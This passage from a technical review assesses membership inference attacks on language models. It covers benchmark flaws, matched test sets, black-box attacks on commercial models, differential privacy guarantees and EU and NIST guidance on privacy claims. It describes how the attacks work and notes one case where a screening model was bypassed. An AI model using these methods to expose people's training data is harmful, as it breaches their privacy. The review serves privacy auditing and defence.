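| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
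| Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, a simple rule that guesses "member" when every date in the text is before 2023 found 52.3% of members at a 5% FPR, more than the best attack did. The 94.7% comes from a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. It was trained on 80% of the labelled records and classified the rest. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on language models, ran a similar classifier on several test sets and found that the most predictive words were mainly years.

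Narrowing the time gap reduces the problem, but even a one-month gap can leave a usable difference. One arXiv set compares papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a March deadline. The blind baseline's lead on this set is too small to mean much, especially since Das and colleagues had to rebuild the set because the original is not public.

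Features other than dates can also give away membership. The non-member captions in LAION-MI are machine translations into English, and certain characters, including Russian letters, are much more common in the member captions. The captions were selected to make members and non-members hard to tell apart on average, but this left some unusual captions that were easy to classify.

Das and colleagues conclude that results on these sets provide no evidence about leakage. When the blind score is high, an attack's AUROC cannot show whether the attack found any leakage. As with the fine-tuned models, running the attack on a model trained on neither group would measure the mismatch between members and non-members. A blind AUROC of 0.5 rules out only the differences that the classifier can detect, and a bag-of-words classifier cannot detect differences in phrasing or word order.

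### Held-out data from the Pile

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took their non-members from the Pile's test portion, which the models did not train on. Three of the attacks were loss, reference-model and Min-K%. The fourth, Zlib, divides the loss by the text's compressed size to correct for repetitive text. The fifth compares the text's loss with the losses of slightly altered copies.

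The best attack on the largest model had an AUROC of 0.558 across the Pile as a whole. The highest AUROC was 0.717, on GitHub code, and no AUROC outside GitHub code reached 0.6.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that the models are trained on a huge amount of text, most of it about once. AUROC rose early in training and then declined as training used more data. In a separate set of models, it increased with the number of passes over the same data.

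The second is that members and non-members share much of their wording. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also occurred in the training data, compared with 76.9% for GitHub. The attacks did better when Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%.

This filter creates a new mismatch. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, ran the loss attack on the seven-word version of this test set. Their results for Pythia 6.9B can be compared with those of Duan and colleagues for the same model and attack without the filter:

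| Source of text | Average overlap before filtering | AUROC, ordinary non-members | AUROC, low-overlap non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 33% | 0.514 | 0.664 |
| arXiv | 39% | 0.521 | 0.784 |
| PubMed Central | 41% | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| Mathematics exercises | 73% | 0.485 | 0.929 |
| GitHub | 77% | 0.672 | 0.879 |

Both columns use the same model, so greater memorisation does not explain the increase. Part of the increase may be legitimate, because the filter removes non-members that the model has partly seen. But the filter also selects unusual non-members, while the members went through no such selection. For example, the model would predict a mathematics exercise badly if it shared few phrases with thousands of similar exercises, whatever the model had trained on. According to *CheckMIABench*, a bag-of-words classifier reaches an AUROC of up to 0.86 on some of these filtered sets.

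Duan and colleagues also changed a few words in members and found that the attacks confidently classified the altered copies as non-members. This is a weakness in a privacy test, because a model that has memorised a patient's record can reveal the diagnosis even if the attacker's copy differs by a few words.

### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

*CheckMIABench* takes both members and non-members from Pythia's training data, so it doesn't have to search for non-members elsewhere. Pythia's developers shuffled the training sequences and published their order, along with copies of the model saved during training. The benchmark uses the copy from step 97,000 of 143,000, just before the end of the first pass over the data. Sequences used before that step are members, and those not yet used are non-members. The two groups have the same distribution because the shuffle determined which group each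 sequence fell into.

The checkpoint method also avoids a problem with removing duplicates, because it splits the data after deduplication. Suppose the data is split first and a rare document has two copies. If both land in the training portion, deduplicating that portion leaves one. If both land in the test portion, removing only the test documents that also occur in the training data leaves both. Members and non-members then differ in how often they repeat, even though the split was random.

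Four blind classifiers had AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on the Pythia set, as expected for a matched set. Six attacks on five models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, also performed near chance, with AUROCs from 0.487 to 0.513. They included the loss, Min-K% and Zlib attacks, which had scored well on the filtered sets. The standard error was about 0.013, so the test could miss a true AUROC of 0.52 but would detect one of 0.60.

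The result that stands out came from MoPe, an attack that measures how the loss changes when the attacker slightly perturbs the model's weights. At a 1% FPR, it found 2.5% of members on the smallest model and 0.6% on the largest. A result as high as 2.5% would occur by chance in slightly under one test in 100, and there were 30 tests.

Scores this low would not be surprising at ε = 0.1, but these models have no privacy guarantee. The checkpoint method needs the training order and a saved intermediate model, which many developers do not release.

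### Matching quality, dates and wording

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested finished models instead. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public data for every stage of training: pre-training on web text, code and papers, a shorter "mid-training" stage on selected data, and post-training on instructions and answers. They matched members and non-members in several steps:

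1. They took non-members from the same sources as the training data, using either held-out records or records that the developers had left out.
2. They discarded any non-member if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.3%.
3. Where the developers had kept only text above a quality threshold, they chose members just above it and non-members just below it.
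4. They searched for a set of members with similar word frequencies to the non-members and, where the data had dates, a similar range of dates.

A blind bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on each of the nine types of data. Shi and colleagues then ran 18 attacks on models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The simple Zlib attack and an attack that learns from labelled members and non-members tied for the best average AUROC, at 0.68. Zlib averaged 0.59 on pre-training data, 0.78 on mid-training data and 0.67 on post-training data.

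The differences between stages came mainly from mathematics problems written for training or testing models. The more effective attacks had an average AUROC of 0.88 for the school problems in GSM8K and 0.59 for all data other than such problem sets. On the largest model, Zlib reached 0.99 for GSM8K. Repetition alone does not explain the high AUROC for GSM8K, because each GSM8K member occurred about six times in the training data, while the web pages occurred about nine times and had an average AUROC of only 0.62.

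The Zlib score of 0.59 for pre-training data is unlikely to be due to chance, although some types of data had only about 150 records in each group. It is clearly above the 0.50 that Zlib scored in *CheckMIABench*. OLMo 2 may leak more, as some of its models are larger and some of its data repeats more often. Step 2 may also have raised the score, because it removes non-members that share long phrases with the training data, while members can share such phrases with any number of other training documents. The non-members may therefore contain fewer stock phrases, which would make them harder to predict. Matching single words would not correct this difference, and a bag-of-words classifier would not detect it.

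Shi and colleagues also built a mismatched version in which they drew the members at random instead of matching them. On web pages about mathematics, this raised the AUROC of the loss attack by 0.29 and lowered the AUROC of the Zlib attack by 0.31, so a small change in how the score is computed can reverse the direction of the error.

### Attacks with many reference models

The near-chance results on Pythia could mean that the models leak very little or that the attacks are weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this by running LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, at large scale. They pre-trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. In each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of a fixed pool, so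 members and non-members differ only by chance. The attacker had 128 reference models with the same architecture as the target.

For the main test, each model was trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

| Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
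| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

All the scores are above chance, so pre-trained models leak membership, though weak attacks can miss it. But none reaches 0.7, even though the attacker knows the training method and can sample from the same data. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar scores at every model size and have no firm explanation for the uneven pattern. When they trained all sizes on the same amount of data, the larger models leaked more.

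Gaussian noise at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limits AUROC to 0.694, and six of the seven models scored below that even though they were trained without differential privacy (ε = ∞). However, that limit applies to any attack on any record, while the scores are averages over ordinary web text for one attack.

The attack was stronger when models were trained in less typical ways, such as with repeated passes over the same data. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, but 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes. This matters for fine-tuning, where developers often train on a small dataset several times.

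The attack was much less reliable for individual texts than one might expect from these averages. Hayes and colleagues estimated the probability that LiRA would correctly flag each member if they retrained the model with a different random seed, which changes the order of the data. For many members, this probability was close to one half, and its standard deviation averaged 0.143. The seed could therefore change the verdict on a particular text, so a single positive result would be weak evidence that the model trained on it. Longer texts and texts used late in training were easier to detect.

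Members that LiRA could detect were still hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

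### Attacks on closed models through text alone

Someone who can only send text to a commercial model and read the replies cannot run LiRA. Two attacks from 2026 are designed for this level of access, and both have high reported AUROCs on well-known commercial models.

Yi and Li call their attack SimMIA. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a text, samples the next word up to 100 times, and then moves forward one word in the text and repeats. The score at each position is the average similarity in meaning between the sampled words and the true word. The attacker then repeats the process with several known non-members placed before the text. The text counts as a likely member if these added passages make the model's guesses worse. Working word by word keeps the model from drifting away from the true text, as it can when it writes a long continuation.

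*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) presents WPMIA, which uses the sampled words to estimate the log-probability of the whole text. It counts words close in meaning to the true word as partial matches, because an exact match may never occur in only ten samples. The attacker makes this estimate for the text alone, for the text placed after known non-members, and for the text placed after known members. The score is the difference between the last two estimates, divided by the first.

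Both papers test their attacks on WikiMIA-25, a newer version of WikiMIA, with about 120 members and 120 non-members of 32 words each. Niu and colleagues also reran SimMIA:

| Model | SimMIA, original run | SimMIA, rerun | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.757 | 0.833 | 0.910 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.782 |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.867 | 0.605 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.749 | 0.630 | 0.659 |
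| Pythia 6.9B | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.890 |

The standard error at chance is about 0.04, so most of these scores are far from 0.5, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the two SimMIA results on Claude. The test set is a larger problem because its members concern events from 2015 and 2016, while its non-members concern events from March to September 2025. This time gap is wider than in the original WikiMIA, where a blind classifier found 94.7% of members at a 5% FPR. WPMIA found 67.3% at the same FPR on GPT-5-Chat. Neither paper reports a blind baseline for the new set.

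The date of a text probably affects its score through the passages placed in front of it. Seven passages about 2025 may lead the model to assign a higher probability to another text about 2025. That would make a non-member from 2025 easier to predict and a member from 2015 harder, even if the model had trained on neither. Niu and colleagues' tests on Pythia 6.9B and the original WikiMIA fit this explanation. Without any passages in front, WPMIA's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on text length. With both member and non-member passages, it was about 0.85. When they swapped three of the seven passages in each group, it fell to 0.49, and with passages of GitHub code it was 0.57. They take this as evidence that the attack needs a real contrast between members and non-members from a suitable domain. But a contrast between old and new events would produce the same pattern.

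An earlier attack, ReCaLL, introduced putting known non-members before the text being tested, and researchers have tried it on matched sets. It uses token probabilities, so it has more information than either text-only attack. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on WikiMIA against Pythia 6.9B, between 0.487 and 0.498 in *CheckMIABench* against smaller Pythia models, and 0.46 on average in *OLMo-Detect*.

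SimMIA and WPMIA also reached average AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.73 against Pythia 6.9B on the Pile, but these tests used the version with low-overlap non-members, on which the plain loss attack averages 0.74. The results suggest that an attacker can recover much of the information in token probabilities from text alone, but they do not show how much of that information concerns membership.

A valid test would be affordable. Testing WPMIA took about 240,000 requests per commercial model and cost $78 to $267, or roughly $0.35 to $1.20 per text. But closed models lack a matched set of non-members, and in practice only the provider can supply one. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the supposed members were in the training data, although old Wikipedia pages very probably were.

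### A model pre-trained with differential privacy

VaultGemma was pre-trained with a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This budget limits the AUROC of a membership inference attack to 0.88. Every score in the main LiRA test was below this limit, even though the models were trained without differential privacy, so an ordinary membership test could not show whether VaultGemma meets its guarantee.

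The guarantee covers the whole training run, including repeated use of the same sequence. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, and the published batch size and number of steps imply that training processed about 53 trillion, so it used each sequence about four times on average. In the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, repeated passes like these made models trained without differential privacy leak more.

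Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation but reports no AUROC. The researchers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if it was identical or differed by at most 10%. They report no memorised samples for VaultGemma and a detectable number for every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

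No cases appeared in a million random samples, so the true rate for this kind of prompt is probably below three per million. But this is weak evidence about membership. Hayes and colleagues' attack reached an AUROC of 0.683 on a 140-million-parameter model with no privacy protection, yet none of the members they checked could be extracted in a realistic number of attempts.

The comparison with other Gemma models also does not separate the effect of privacy from that of model quality. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the non-private Gemma 3 model of similar size answered 40%. A model that has learned less would probably reproduce fewer passages even without a privacy guarantee. A direct test of membership would need sequences that Google had randomly withheld from training, and the VaultGemma team does not describe such a set.

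## What a provider can claim about a model behind an interface

A company or clinic that keeps its model's weights private and lets users send text can claim that a particular membership inference attack scored an AUROC near 0.5, that attacks of a certain kind fail through its interface, or that no attack can exceed a stated limit. According to NIST, a vendor of differential privacy software may promise that nobody can re-identify a person in the data, and a lack of standards makes the technology harder to use well.

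### Three claims and their evidence

A provider that claims "this attack scored near 0.5" is describing one experiment. To support the claim, it has to name the attack and its level of access, and report how many members and non-members it tested. Both groups have to come from the same population, with no differences in date or source, and the test has to be large enough to detect leakage. The provider should also run the attack on a copy of the model trained without protection, where the AUROC should be well above 0.5. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the score is near 0.5 because the model is private or because the attack is weak. Even a sound result is weak evidence about the privacy of a few unusual patients, because AUROC averages over all the records.

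The claim that "attacks of this kind fail through this interface" also covers attacks that nobody has tried. To support it, the provider needs results from several attacks, including at least one adapted to its defence, and the tests should include planted records that leak easily. The tests must use the interface as users find it, with the same reply lengths, sampling settings and query limits. One new attack can still disprove the claim. In *ContextLeak*, a screening model stopped requests for the whole prompt but let through questions about a single planted record. The provider can also make the claim false by allowing longer replies or adding an option to return probabilities, so the claim should be dated.

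A provider needs a proof to claim that no attack can exceed this limit, however many attacks have failed. This requires a differentially private procedure, code that implements the procedure correctly, and an account of everything the provider has released from the data. An audit with planted records can only refute the limit. Typical errors include adding too little noise, as Xia and colleagues found in one prompting method, and leaving trial training runs out of the account. Even a correct limit may cover too little, for example if it protects one message when a patient has sent fifty.

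### What hiding token probabilities does

Hiding token probabilities blocks the standard attacks, but an attacker can still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, because the model samples its text from them.

Suppose a record in the prompt raises the probability of a label from 0.90 to 0.92. If the attacker asks the same question n times, the share of replies with that label has a standard error of about √(0.9 × 0.1/n). With 100 replies, the standard error is 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 difference. With 900 replies, it falls to 0.01, so the difference is two standard errors.

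A provider that hides token probabilities can make them harder to estimate from repeated queries by limiting queries, or by returning its first reply whenever someone repeats a question. An attacker may respond by rewording the question or opening more accounts. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeating a question reveals almost nothing new, but a reply can still copy a private record word for word. Hiding probabilities does not protect against people who can access the weights, such as staff, a hosting company or a thief.

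A privacy guarantee from private training holds whether or not the provider returns probabilities, while a guarantee on generated answers covers only what the system releases. The latter doesn't cover prompt logs, for example, or the private examples a clinic sends to another company when it builds its chatbot on that company's model. With methods such as PoEtry, the guarantee holds only if the provider hides the probabilities.

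### How answers use up the budget

When a system answers from private examples, the simplest way to find the total privacy budget it has used is to add the ε values of its answers. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a NIST draft, gives the example of ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each, for a total of 1.

A clinic's chatbot might sort questions into "urgent" and "routine" by a noisy vote among groups of past cases. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 14.1 to each count gives μ = √2/14.1 = 0.1 for one answer, or ε = 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Simple addition gives ε = 34 for 100 answers, which allows an attacker to be practically certain of membership.

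A tighter rule takes into account that independent noise partly cancels out. Over k answers, the shifts caused by one record can add up to kμ, but the standard deviation of the noise grows only to √k, so the combined μ is μ√k. Dong and colleagues proved that this limit holds even if the attacker chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. The table converts the combined μ back to ε with figures from Kulynych and Honkela:

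| Answers | ε by simple addition | Combined μ | ε by the tighter rule, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.528 |
| 25 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.638 |
| 100 | 34 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.760 |
| 225 | 77 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 0.856 |
| 400 | 136 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.921 |

The AUROC limits come from the combined μ. Simple addition also adds up δ, which reaches 0.004 after 400 answers.

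Even with the tighter rule, the clinic has to stop after 25 answers or switch to new examples to keep the AUROC limit at 0.64. To give 10,000 answers within the same limit, it would need μ = 0.005 per answer, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of 283 to each count. The right label would then need a lead of about 800 votes to win 98% of the time. Each vote requires a separate group of examples and a separate call to the model, so a busy chatbot could hardly work this way.

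The clinic has to count answers to all users against a single privacy budget, because several people can pool what they learn. Repeating a stored answer uses none of the budget. The clinic could also use the whole budget once, by generating artificial examples with differential privacy and using only those in its prompts. Later answers would then use no more of the budget, by the post-processing property.

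### The European test for anonymity

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that such models are not always anonymous and that national authorities have to judge each case.

A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant "for any data subject": that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with their cost, the time they take and the technology available.

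The EDPB says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios and lists it among the attacks that providers could test. But it warns that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. An AUROC near 0.5 is therefore worth including in the provider's documentation but cannot establish anonymity. AUROC is also a poor fit for the words "any data subject" because it averages over records.

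A differential privacy guarantee fits the EDPB's test for anonymity better because it covers every record, and the EDPB tells authorities to check whether the provider used such techniques. However, its guidance gives no acceptable value for ε or AUROC and treats no single measure as conclusive, so a provider cannot conclude from ε = 2 alone that its model is anonymous.

Restricting outputs, for example by hiding probabilities, addresses only part of the test. The EDPB accepts that such restrictions might make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but notes that they may not affect direct extraction. Authorities should also consider direct access to the model and the possibility that the model leaks. They may still reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, and may expect different levels of testing.

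The provider's documents should ideally include the threat model, an analysis of the model's theoretical resistance, and the results of attacks, including who ran them, when, how and to what extent. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may find that the provider failed in its duty of accountability.

The opinion covers models trained on personal data, so it does not directly address private examples in prompts. A clinic that stores patients' messages to use as prompt examples still holds personal data, however much noise it adds to the answers.

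The EDPB has since published broader draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and took comments until October 30, 2026. In *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou (2026) explains that under the draft the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use. A model might therefore be anonymous for users who see only text but not for the provider that holds the weights. Access restrictions would then matter more in law, though mainly for the users.

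### NIST's guidelines on differential privacy claims

NIST's guidelines help readers judge whether a differential privacy guarantee provides the protection it appears to promise. The draft by Near and Darais arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with the privacy parameter ε and the unit of privacy at the top. The middle contains correct algorithms, security and side channels (unintended routes by which information escapes, such as response times). The bottom contains access control, assumptions about whom to trust, and data collection. Each part depends on those below it. For instance, if someone steals the raw data, the guarantee for that dataset no longer protects the people in it. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz published the final version in March 2025.

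The draft also warns against comparing guarantees by ε alone when their δ or units differ. Near and Darais recommend using existing libraries where possible, because it is easy to make mistakes in new code. They hope for a standard and a certification process that would let non-experts rely on a certificate instead of judging the details themselves.

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about someone from facts about a group. If a clinic's chatbot learns from thousands of messages that a drug often causes insomnia, a user can guess that a neighbour who takes it sleeps badly. The guess would be just as good if the neighbour's messages had never been in the data.

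### Reporting a guarantee

Gomez and colleagues argue that a published guarantee should consist of one or two numbers, allow comparisons between systems, and describe the real protection accurately. A single pair of ε and δ doesn't meet the last two requirements, so they propose reporting the smallest μ whose curve covers the full ROC limit. They measure how well μ fits by its regret, which is the distance the exact limit would have to move, both upwards and to the left, to cover the curve for μ. If the regret is small, the provider can report μ as the whole guarantee.

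For one image classifier trained with DP-SGD, the regret was 0.1% for μ and 21.7% for the usual ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, ε with δ = 0 had slightly lower regret than μ (3.43% against 3.70%). A provider should therefore choose the measure that suits its method, and can publish the full curve if the regret is large. For PoEtry's random labels, the suitable measure is the pure ε from its proof.

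A reader also needs to know which data the guarantee protects, what counts as one record, and whether the guarantee concerns removing a record or replacing it. The total privacy budget should account for every training run on the data and, for private prompts, the maximum number of answers. The provider should also say what the system does when it reaches that maximum.

### What budget is acceptable

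Near and Darais report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases, though many real systems have used values up to 20. They add that values near 20 may give meaningful protection in some situations, but not always. Ponomareva and colleagues call any ε below 10 reasonable.

To convert a recommended ε into μ, Kulynych and Honkela suggest dividing it by five, or by three if very unlikely events don't matter. An ε of 1 then becomes a μ of 0.2 (AUROC limit 0.56) or 0.33 (AUROC limit 0.59). Choosing μ to match the AUROC limit for ε = 1 would instead give μ = 0.87. At an FPR of 0.1%, this allows a TPR 13 times the FPR, compared with 2.7 times under pure differential privacy. Anyone who chooses a budget by AUROC alone can therefore accept much more risk to the few people an attacker is surest about.

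Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, object from the other side. They argue that membership tests exaggerate the danger and lead developers to add noise that makes models less useful. In their view, an attack is a real threat only if it meets five conditions:

- Membership could reveal something sensitive and new.
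- The model does not overfit, with at most a ten-point gap between its accuracy on training and test data.
- The model is good enough for someone to deploy.
- At least 95% of the flagged records are members when only 10% of the candidates are.
- The attack costs clearly less than training the model.

The precision condition limits the privacy budget ε. If 10% of the candidates are members, reaching 95% precision means raising the odds of membership from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171. Pure differential privacy rules this out if ε is below ln 171, or about 5.1. If half of the candidates are members, the factor is 19 and ε has to stay below 2.9. Depending on the member ratio, budgets of about 3 to 5 would therefore satisfy a standard that many people would call lenient.

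This standard suits harms that require near-certainty, such as proof in court, but it suits a clinic less well because an employer or insurer might act on a 60% suspicion that someone is a patient. Language model providers also can't rely much on the cost condition, since the text-only attack by Niu and colleagues cost about a dollar or less per text. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer wrote their conditions for classifiers, and their argument against strong noise depends on how much usefulness a particular system would lose.

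### A worked disclosure

The following example is imaginary. A clinic with about 22,000 patients fine-tunes an open model on their messages with DP-SGD and offers it as a chatbot. It decides separately and at random for each patient whether to withhold all of that patient's messages, with a probability of one in eleven. Training then clips each patient's combined contribution, so the guarantee applies to patients rather than messages. The clinic publishes this description of the guarantee:

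| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | μ = 0.5, which implies ε = 2.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Unit | All messages from one patient, added or removed |
| Included in the total | Every training run on these messages, including trial runs |
| Access and queries | Any access to the finished model, with no limit on queries |
| Limit for any attack | AUROC of 0.638; TPR of 3.4% at an FPR of 1% |
| Not covered | The open model's original training data, records that the chatbot looks up, conversation logs, theft of the raw messages |

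The clinic then tests 500 randomly chosen patients from the training data against 2,000 withheld patients, a ratio of 1:4. One attack compares the model's loss with the loss of a reference model trained on none of these 2,500 patients. The other attack samples words through the public interface. As a check, the clinic also trains a copy of the model on the same patients without noise and runs the first attack on it. The clinic keeps this copy offline and deletes it afterwards.

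| Attack | Access | Model | AUROC (95% interval) | TPR at 1% FPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Token probabilities, staff only | Chatbot | 0.521 (0.493–0.549) | 1.4% (0.6–2.9%) |
| Word sampling | Text only | Chatbot | 0.508 (0.480–0.536) | 1.0% (0.3–2.3%) |
| Reference model | Token probabilities, staff only | Copy without noise | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) | 8.0% (5.8–10.7%) |

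The AUROC intervals for the chatbot use the standard error at chance, which is 0.014 for these numbers of patients. The TPR intervals are calculated as if the threshold were fixed, although the clinic set it by allowing 20 false positives among the 2,000 withheld patients.

The clinic can claim from the test that two attacks scored close to chance and that one of them works on an unprotected copy. It has no such check for word sampling, so that attack's low score is weaker evidence. The limit of 0.638 comes from the training procedure and would be the same if the clinic had run no attacks.

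Patients may find probabilities easier to understand than AUROC. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a person's messages were in the training data. A positive result from an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can raise this to at most 27%. If the attack wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members, the maximum is 35%, but it would then detect fewer than one member in 200.

The clinic should not tell patients that the chatbot "cannot reveal" whether it was trained on their messages, or that the model is legally anonymous. The clinic also has to update the disclosure whenever it trains on the same messages again. A second model with μ = 0.5 would raise the combined μ to 0.71 and the AUROC limit to 0.69 for anyone who can use both models.
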